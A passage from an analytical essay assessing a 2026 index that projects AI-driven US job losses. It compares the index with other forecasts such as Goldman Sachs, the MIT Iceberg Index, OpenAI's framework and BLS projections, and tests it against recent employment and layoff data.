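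Briggs and Dong expect most displaced workers to find other jobs. In the past, each percentage point of productivity growth from technology raised unemployment by about 0.3 points, and the effect disappeared within two years. A 15% productivity gain spread over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which would add 0.45 points to unemployment, close to the half point they forecast.

In June 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate to about 9%, or 15 million workers over ten years. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) attributes the change to a new method. The new estimate measures the flow of people out of their jobs instead of the number unemployed, so it includes people who quickly start another job and may never show up as unemployed. The bank still assumes 15% productivity growth, and the new method assumes that each 1% of that growth raises job destruction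 by 0.5% to 0.6%. The 9% comes from multiplying 15 by 0.6. Because the productivity assumption is unchanged, the higher estimate doesn't reflect a new view of what AI can do.

*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest version, from October. Briggs still expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers, and says slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. He also found that automation eliminates jobs mainly in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technology disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows this pattern, the timing of job losses will depend heavily on the economy, which the Tufts index leaves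 out.

#### Why the agreement on 6% proves little

When Digital Planet released its index, its median of 6% almost matched Goldman's 6–7%. The ranges were also close, since Digital Planet's range of 2.7 to 19.5 million jobs is about 2% to 13% of the jobs in the index. But Digital Planet expects the losses to happen faster. Losing 6% of jobs in two to five years means losing 1.2% to 3% a year, while Goldman's original figure works out to about 0.65% a year.

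Both figures also scale with a number the researchers assumed. If Briggs and Dong had expected a productivity gain of 30%, their method would have given 12–14%. Digital Planet could have changed its total substantially by choosing a different starting point than 25% or a different projection than five units. Two models with adjustable inputs can easily produce the same number by coincidence, and Goldman's estimate has since moved to 9% even though its assumption about AI didn't change.

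The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast has a time horizon closer to the index's, told Goldman Sachs in mid-2026 that he expected net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years. He thinks most employers lack reliable, easy-to-use applications built on AI models, except for coding. His figure subtracts new jobs and the index's doesn't, so his forecast could be consistent with a gross loss of 6% if AI also created enough jobs.

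### MIT's Iceberg Index

The *Iceberg Index*, a 2025 study by researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimates that AI can perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. The researchers simulated 151 million workers in 923 occupations. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes the index as a measure of technical exposure.

The Iceberg figure is a share of wages, but some coverage reported it as a share of jobs. *The ‘Iceberg Index’*, a post on the careers blog The Interview Guys, says that AI "can already replace nearly 12% of U.S. jobs". If AI could do skills worth a tenth of the wages in every occupation, the Iceberg figure would be 10%, but every job might still need a person for the rest of the work.

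The two studies cover about the same number of workers and a similar wage bill, so their dollar figures are roughly comparable. The Tufts median of $757 billion is a little under two-thirds of Iceberg's estimate of the value of all the work AI could do in 2025, while the fast scenario, at $1.5 trillion, exceeds that estimate. The fast scenario can be larger because the Tufts scenarios look ahead and count the whole wage of each lost job, including pay for tasks that AI can't do. But it would require either much better AI or employers who cut whole jobs when AI can do only part of the work.

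### OpenAI's four groups

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), produced for OpenAI, sorts 921 occupations into four groups. The groups depend on whether AI can do much of the work, whether the job still needs a person, and whether lower prices would attract enough new customers to keep people employed.

| Group | Share of jobs | Task time that AI could affect | Task time where people already use ChatGPT |
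|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90% | 24% |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | 67% | 15% |
| Could grow | 12% | 72% | 23% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | 6% |

The 18% is three times the index's 6%, but it counts everyone in the higher-risk occupations, about 27 million people, whether or not they lose their jobs. Richmond says the categories "are not job-loss forecasts". The number of jobs in the second group may also fall, because each worker can do more. In OpenAI's later version for Europe, *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, the higher-risk group is smaller than in the United States.

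The last column shows that people use ChatGPT almost as much for work in the occupations that could grow as in those at higher risk. This is a problem for the Tufts method, because an index that starts from chatbot use and leaves out customer demand would tend to project large losses for both.

Richmond handles usage more carefully than Digital Planet in several ways. Its ChatGPT data include only work-related conversations, and it weights tasks by the time they take instead of how often people do them. A cap also keeps very heavy use of ChatGPT for one task from counting for more than that task's share of working time.

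The estimates of customer demand are much weaker. Richmond had OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 estimate how much more people would buy if an occupation's output became 10% cheaper. If they bought 15% more, the *price elasticity* would be 1.5, ignoring the minus sign. When elasticity is above 1, spending on the work rises as its price falls. For teachers, GPT-5.4 gave 0.3 to 0.45, while the published study Richmond cites found 0.72. Richmond calls the two sets of estimates largely consistent, which seems generous. He acknowledges that elasticity is the least directly observed part of the framework.

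OpenAI's material is also inconsistent about software developers. Richmond places them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and Morningstar reports that software engineering is among the fields that could grow, but OpenAI's summary lists software developers among the jobs likely to reorganise. In the Tufts index, they are among the occupations with the largest total income losses.

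### Allowing for costly mistakes and for agents

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) ranks 923 occupations by how easily AI could take over their work, with a penalty for tasks where mistakes are expensive or dangerous. Four openly available language models rated each of O*NET's 2,087 Detailed Work Activities on whether AI could do it and how much harm a failure would cause. An activity scores 1 if AI can do all of it and mistakes would do little harm. The score can't exceed 0.3 if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, and it is 0 if a mistake could kill someone.

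A task then gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity. In Gao and Huang's example, AI can easily do four of a task's five activities, but the fifth is too dangerous to hand over. The average score would be 0.8, but the task scores 0 because someone still has to be there for the fifth activity. The Tufts index has no equivalent rule.

The two rankings still have a lot in common. Editors, mathematicians, technical writers and database architects are near the top of both. Gao and Huang put historians 11th and creative writers 13th, and give dishwashers a score of 0. Gao and Huang used no chatbot records, so the high rankings of editors and historians don't depend entirely on who uses Claude or Copilot.

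Computer programmers and web designers rank near the top of the Tufts list but are not in Gao and Huang's top 15. Data scientists rank first in Gao and Huang's list, with a score of 0.71, and the top 15 also includes word processors, data entry keyers, receptionists and fashion designers.

Gao and Huang tested harsher and milder penalties, and the order of occupations hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.98. They did not vary the models' ratings, which are less certain. Human experts largely agreed with the models about what AI can do (a correlation of 0.88), but managers and legal specialists agreed with them much less about the harm from mistakes (0.53). Gao and Huang say their penalty values are too rough for calculating total job losses, so their study can't provide an estimate to compare with the 9.3 million figure.

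#### AI agents in five regions

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) score 236 occupations by how much of the work AI agents could complete from start to finish. They multiply each task's importance by AI's ability to do it, how well an agent could manage without handing over to a person, and the assumed level of local adoption.

Gupta and Kumar cover finance, law, health care, sales and office work but leave out computing and writing, so their ranking doesn't include the occupations that come first in the Tufts index. Market research analysts and judges tie for the highest score in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2027. Market research analysts also rank high in the Tufts index, with a projected job loss of 35%. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that constitutional protections make judges hard to replace, and that the score reflects only the technical side of the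 work.

Gupta and Kumar's regional results depend heavily on the adoption curves they assumed and on where they set the threshold for moderate risk. By 2027, 71% of the occupations pass that threshold in the Bay Area, compared with none in Seattle, Austin, Boston or New York. But Gupta and Kumar assigned the Bay Area an earlier and faster adoption curve, and occupations in the other cities are often just below the threshold. In Seattle, for example, financial occupations average 0.31, and the threshold is 0.35. With slower adoption everywhere, the Bay Area's share falls to 2.5%.

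The Tufts index makes the opposite simplification by assuming that an occupation has the same loss everywhere. Letting losses vary by city, as Gupta and Kumar do, is more realistic in principle, but they had no direct measurements of how quickly firms in each city adopt agents. Their differences between cities are therefore no better established than the Tufts index's assumption that there are none.

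### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead and revises its projections every year. From 2024 to 2034, it expects employment to fall by 6% for computer programmers, grow by 4% for writers and authors, and grow by 15% for software developers, software testers and quality assurance analysts combined.

The Bureau's projections are net changes from all causes, including growth in demand, so some gap between them and the index is expected. But if AI eliminated 57% of writers' jobs, 43 of every 100 would remain, and those would have to multiply by 2.4 to reach the 104 the Bureau projects for 2034. For programmers, the 45 remaining jobs would have to slightly more than double, to 94. It is hard to see where so much new work would come from within a decade, so the two projections are nearly incompatible.

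The Bureau relies heavily on past trends and generally expects technology to affect employment gradually. That assumption has usually been sensible, but it would lead the Bureau to miss a sudden change, and AI agents have improved greatly since it made these projections. As of the end of 2026, its forecast for programmers probably looks too mild. It is still useful that the Bureau separates programmers, who mainly write code, from software developers, who design software.

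### The figures side by side

| Estimate | What it counts | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Jobs Risk Index | Jobs lost, with no new jobs subtracted | 2–5 years | 6% (range 2–13%) |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | Workers displaced, most of whom find other jobs | About 10 years | 6–7% (range 3–14%) |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Workers displaced, counted as they leave their jobs | About 10 years | Up to 9%, plus 3% from slower hiring |
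| Acemoglu | Net job losses | 5 years | Less than 2–4% |
| Iceberg Index | Wages for skills that AI can perform | Present | 11.7% of wages |
| Richmond | Jobs in each group of occupations | Short term | 18% at higher risk, 12% could grow |
| Gao and Huang | Occupations scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 | 1–3 years | 41 of 923 |
| Gupta and Kumar | Occupations at moderate risk in the Bay Area | 2027 and 2030 | 71% and 93% of 236 |
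| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Net change in employment from all causes | 2024–2034 | Programmers −6%, writers +4%, software developers and testers +15% |

### Why similar rankings are weak support

Most of these studies rank writing, editing and data work near the top and manual work near the bottom. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the studies are not independent.

Richmond, Gao and Huang, Gupta and Kumar, and Digital Planet all take their descriptions of jobs from O*NET. If O*NET leaves out something that keeps people in a job, such as knowing which colleague to ask, all four will miss it. The database also changes slowly, and Gao and Huang point out that it can't show new tasks such as checking the work of AI systems.

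Some studies also reuse each other's scores. Richmond's measure of what AI can do comes from Eloundou and colleagues, whose scores carry the most weight in Digital Planet's exposure ranking. Gupta and Kumar report rank correlations of 0.72 with the Eloundou measure and 0.84 with the Felten measure, and treat these as outside confirmation. But they built their capability scores from the same O*NET abilities as Felten and colleagues, using a similar method, so a high correlation with the Felten measure was likely.

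Studies based on records from different chatbots can share the same error. Digital Planet and Richmond both compare an activity's share of chatbot use with its share of American work, so both tend to overstate how much of an editor's job AI does. Richmond's cap limits the overstatement.

Studies can also disagree a lot despite a high correlation. If two studies both put every desk job in the top half of the ranking and every manual job in the bottom half, then ordered the jobs within each half at random, their rank correlation would still be about 0.75. The actual studies often disagree on the difficult question of which desk jobs AI will eliminate, as they do for programmers and software developers.

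### Is the index the first of its kind?

The Fletcher School calls the index a "first-of-its-kind data-driven framework" and says it goes beyond earlier studies by measuring vulnerability to job loss instead of only exposure to AI.

Most parts of the index had precedents. In the best-known earlier ranking, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored 702 American occupations for the risk of computerisation and found 47% of employment at high risk. Gupta and Kumar recount that later researchers looked at tasks instead of whole occupations and lowered the estimate to between 9% and 14% across developed countries. Felten and colleagues published AI exposure scores for industries and places in 2021. The Iceberg Index put a dollar value on exposed work in 2025, and Goldman Sachs had already estimated job displacement for the whole country.

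The American AI Jobs Risk Index starts from recorded chatbot use, projects the percentage of jobs lost in each of hundreds of occupations, and then estimates the jobs and income lost in 530 local areas. This combination seems to be new, since no other AI estimate in the table does all three. The most original step is using Autor and Thompson's employment formula to estimate job losses from automated tasks. The local figures add less information than one might expect from 530 areas, because they reflect only each area's mix of occupations.

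The School's word "measuring" is too strong, since the index projects job losses that haven't happened. It is arguably the most detailed published scenario of where AI might eliminate American jobs.

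## What employment data have shown so far

The median scenario, in which AI eliminates 9.3 million jobs, implies average losses of 155,000 jobs a month over five years, or about 388,000 a month over two. Official figures to November 2026 show no national loss on that scale, although employers are adding few jobs and some industries near the top of the index's ranking are shrinking.

### The national figures

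Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its figures for September and October by a total of 78,000. Yet Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports unemployment of 4.0%, below October's 4.1%. Economists found the combination confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

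One month of payroll data shows little. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant, so even a loss of 155,000 would only just qualify.

Payrolls grew by 783,000 between November 2025 and November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| | Jobs per month |
|---|---|
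| Median scenario, spread over two years | −388,000 |
| Median scenario, spread over five years | −155,000 |
| Slow scenario, spread over five years | −45,000 |
| Actual net change, November 2025 to November 2026 | +65,000 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the index counts lost jobs without subtracting new ones. If AI had been eliminating 155,000 jobs a month, the rest of the economy would have had to add 220,000 a month to produce the actual result, or about 453,000 if AI had been eliminating jobs at the two-year pace. Adding 220,000 a month is conceivable, but 453,000 is hard to believe in a year of weak hiring.

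Unemployment has also fallen, from 4.5% in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share of adults working or looking for work changed little between January and October, which suggests that the fall wasn't mainly due to people giving up the search for work.

### The sectors at the top of the ranking

The official sectors are broader than those in the index, so the comparison is rough. The table spreads each projected loss evenly over five years.

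| Official sector | Projected loss per year | Actual net change, November 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 104,000 | −105,000 |
| Financial activities (projection excludes real estate) | About 200,000 | −102,000 |
| Professional and business services | About 510,000 | +210,000 |

The information sector is shrinking at almost exactly the projected five-year pace, and the decline has sped up. It lost 35,000 jobs between January and December 2025, then another 108,000 by October 2026. Its unemployment rate that month was 6.4%, compared with 3.9% for the whole workforce before seasonal adjustment.

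This match is weak support for the index because the sector has other problems. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), an analysis on a financial blog, attributes the decline first to companies correcting their excessive hiring during the pandemic and then to AI. It adds that many of the workers now do similar work at workplaces that statisticians assign to other sectors. The sector also includes film studios and telecoms companies. Its employment had already fallen for about a decade after the dotcom crash of 2000, for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

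Finance employment is shrinking at about half the projected pace, and some of the decline comes from mortgage lending, which collapsed when interest rates rose in 2022.

Employment in professional and business services contradicts the projection most clearly. The sector covers three of the index's industries (professional and technical firms, head offices, and administrative support). The index projects that these will lose about 2.6 million jobs combined, but the sector has grown since October 2025. In October 2026 alone, professional and technical firms added 33,000 jobs and head offices added 9,000.

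AI may be creating some of these jobs. The sector includes many technology workers, and according to Wolf Street, spending on AI infrastructure has also supported employment in construction, which added 93,000 jobs over the year, and manufacturing, which added 104,000. A sector could therefore lose about as many jobs to AI as projected and still grow.

### Announced layoffs

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts between January and November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to the *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026). More than half of the decline came from government, which had made very large cuts in 2025. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, 16% more than a year earlier. Insurers' cuts more than doubled to 13,921, and their November total was the highest on record.

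Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the year's job cuts, or 21%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* from the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026). That is about 13,000 a month, one-twelfth of the monthly rate if the job losses in the index's median scenario were spread over five years.

The monthly figures vary widely because a few large companies can dominate them. AI-related cuts in November were more than 16 times October's and made up 28% of all cuts that month. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies". Some of these plans run for years, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That workforce includes factory and distribution workers, whose jobs the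 index mostly treats as safe because they are physical.

Company announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs because they could overstate or understate it. Employers may exaggerate AI's role to avoid admitting that they overhired, as Brookings points out in a review of the evidence. But a company that stops replacing people who leave makes no announcement, and Digital Planet expects much of the job loss to happen that way.

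### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of reduced hiring comes from the payroll records that ADP processes for American employers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the August update to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses these records. The new results run to June 2026.

They group occupations by exposure to AI and compare changes in employment across the groups for workers of the same age. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

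Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and the study doesn't establish that AI caused the rest. The figure is therefore not the share of young workers' jobs that AI has eliminated, though news reports can easily make it sound that way.

Some details fit the index's account of how job loss would begin. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that they are dismissing more. As in the earlier data, the gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work, which is further evidence against Digital Planet's "displacement pipeline".

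The effects found so far are much smaller than the losses the index projects. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across the economy. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of employed Americans. In an occupation with that share of young workers, a 19% shortfall among them would reduce the occupation's total employment by less than 2%.

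Reduced hiring could have a larger effect over time, because the young workers who were not hired will also be missing from older age groups a few years later. But hiring would have to fall drastically to produce the losses at the top of the ranking. For an occupation to shrink by 55% in five years without layoffs, about 15% of its workers would have to leave every year and employers would have to replace none of them.

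The update also suggests why the age groups differ. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on *codified knowledge*, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice. This makes sense because language models learn mostly from written material. The index cannot represent this difference between age groups because it gives each occupation a single percentage loss for workers of all ages.

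### Unemployment among exposed workers

Anthropic looked for the same effect in unemployment and found little. Its March study, *Labor market impacts of AI*, introduced *observed exposure*, which is based on how much people use Claude for tasks that a language model could in theory speed up, with more weight given to automated and work-related use. This measure is closer to the index's approach than a purely theoretical score is, although the study doesn't project job losses.

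The study found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed jobs. It did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely statistically significant.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, again found, using newer data, that unemployment had not worsened for exposed workers compared with others. He also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. There is no occupation in O*NET for which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their errors.

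Anthropic has a commercial interest in reassuring employers and governments, but McCrory's conclusion contradicts its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Independent research also supports McCrory's conclusion. Brookings cites a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, which used the government's household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations than among others.

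These findings are compatible with the payroll study because unemployment statistics by occupation are based on a person's last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst doesn't count as an unemployed analyst. The general figures for young people are also inconclusive. Unemployment among 20-to-24-year-olds was 7.1% in the summer, 8.0% in September and 7.5% in October.

The unemployment evidence is relevant to the index mainly because it rules out a wave of layoffs in exposed occupations so far. It is less informative about jobs that employers eliminate by leaving them unfilled.

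### Lower pay with the same number of workers

The study by the asset manager Apollo covered 321 occupations and found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth but no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily with the change in other occupations. This removes the effects of fixed differences between occupations and of trends that affect all occupations equally.

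They estimate that 5.8 million workers together lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. This suggests that the 6.7% decline they report is relative to what workers' pay would otherwise have been.

The losses fall on different workers from those the index identifies as at risk. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% in service work. In the index, the jobs at risk pay well above average, and most service workers face little risk. The decline in service work is so large that something other than AI probably contributed. Pay for low-wage work rose unusually fast just after the pandemic. A return to normal after 2023 could look like an effect of AI if it was stronger in the occupations that use Claude.

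If Edlich and Slok are right, the index is weakest where it converts lost tasks into lost jobs. It would project job losses that don't happen and miss pay cuts. Autor and Thompson's theory allows for pay cuts without job losses when AI takes over the harder part of a job, but Digital Planet uses only their results on employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with the effect so far appearing mainly in employment and not in base pay. The two studies cover different groups, which may explain part of the conflict. Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations, where a fall in hiring among the youngest workers would barely change total employment. But that can't explain the pay result, because young workers usually earn less than their colleagues, so hiring fewer of them should raise an occupation's average pay.

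### Interest rates and overhiring

Much of the weakness in exposed jobs may have nothing to do with AI. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the weakness began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was available.

One study used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group were to be claiming benefits. This likelihood is usually much lower in groups more exposed to AI, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. But the likelihood in the most exposed groups levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when any effect of AI should have grown.

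The change closely follows the Federal Reserve's interest rate, which began to rise eight months before ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations seemed to suffer a large effect after the release only when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their analysis. Once they included rates, the effect was no longer significant and explained almost none of the variation.

They also considered whether earlier AI could be responsible. GitHub Copilot, which completes computer code, became publicly available in June 2022. It might have affected programmers, but it can't explain the similar rise among office workers, engineers and legal staff at about the same time.

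Unemployment claims miss most new graduates, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and those gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release. Graduates who had taken courses covering skills that language models can perform found work faster after the release, and earned more in their first job if it was in a highly exposed occupation. These results would be unexpected if AI was making those skills worthless.

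Overhiring is the other main rival explanation. Companies that hired too many software developers and analysts in 2021 and 2022 would have cut back afterwards even without AI. Brookings adds that exposed occupations may differ from others in how easily people can do them remotely and how much tariffs affect them.

#### The replies

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap for young workers remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and when they account for remote work and occupations' sensitivity to higher interest rates. They also point out that by November 2022 the position of exposed young workers had only returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level. It later fell below that level, so the decline was more than the end of a hiring boom.

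Their best argument is that the gap grew from 15% to 19% in the last year of data, even though interest rates peaked well before mid-2026. The records of unemployment claims end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn data in December 2024, so Frank and colleagues can't explain the latest increase. Interest rates may still be part of the cause, because borrowing can stay expensive after rates peak. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still linked weak hiring to high rates and inflation.

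Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their results. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but depend more than before on choices in the analysis.

Interest rates and overhiring probably explain most of the early deterioration, while AI is a more likely cause of the widening since 2025. If so, the 19% gap overstates AI's effect, perhaps by a lot, but the effect is growing.

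### Why the lack of a national effect doesn't refute the index

Digital Planet released the index only eight months before the latest jobs figures, and its two-to-five-year horizon ends between 2028 and 2031. Comparing those figures with an even monthly pace is also misleading this early, because the S-shaped curve implies a slow start.

Suppose AI does 1% of a task at the beginning and 60% at the end, as in the baseline projection. The table shows how much of that increase would have happened by November 2026. The amount depends on the length of the horizon and on whether the period starts in March 2026, when Digital Planet released the index, or in August 2025, the month of the Claude records. The job figures assume that every task follows this path and that job losses keep pace with automation.

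| Start of the clock | Five-year horizon | Two-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 2% (about 150,000 jobs) | 7% (about 640,000 jobs) |
| August 2025 | 4% (about 380,000 jobs) | 30% (about 2.8 million jobs) |

A loss of 150,000 or even 380,000 jobs could easily go unnoticed in national statistics, particularly if many of the workers found other work. The evidence does count against the fastest scenario, because if AI had already eliminated 2.8 million jobs, mostly in exposed occupations, unemployment should have risen among exposed workers relative to everyone else.

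Losses should appear earlier in the occupations that use AI most. For a task that starts at 25%, about a fifth of the increase would happen in the first eight months of the five-year path. Employment of programmers and writers is therefore a better early test than the national total, although payroll data don't include self-employed writers.

Most of the studies also use data from before the AI agents of late 2026. Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025, and even the newest payroll results stop in June 2026. Brookings warns that findings about one generation of AI can quickly become obsolete, and that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

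Earlier technologies spread slowly through the economy, which helps explain why the data show so little effect from AI. That history also casts doubt on the index's timeline, because if AI spreads as slowly, 9.3 million jobs won't disappear by 2031. So far, the mix of occupations has changed at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

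The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, now plans to update their main results every month. If the median scenario is right, the employment gap should spread from young workers to experienced ones over the next few years.
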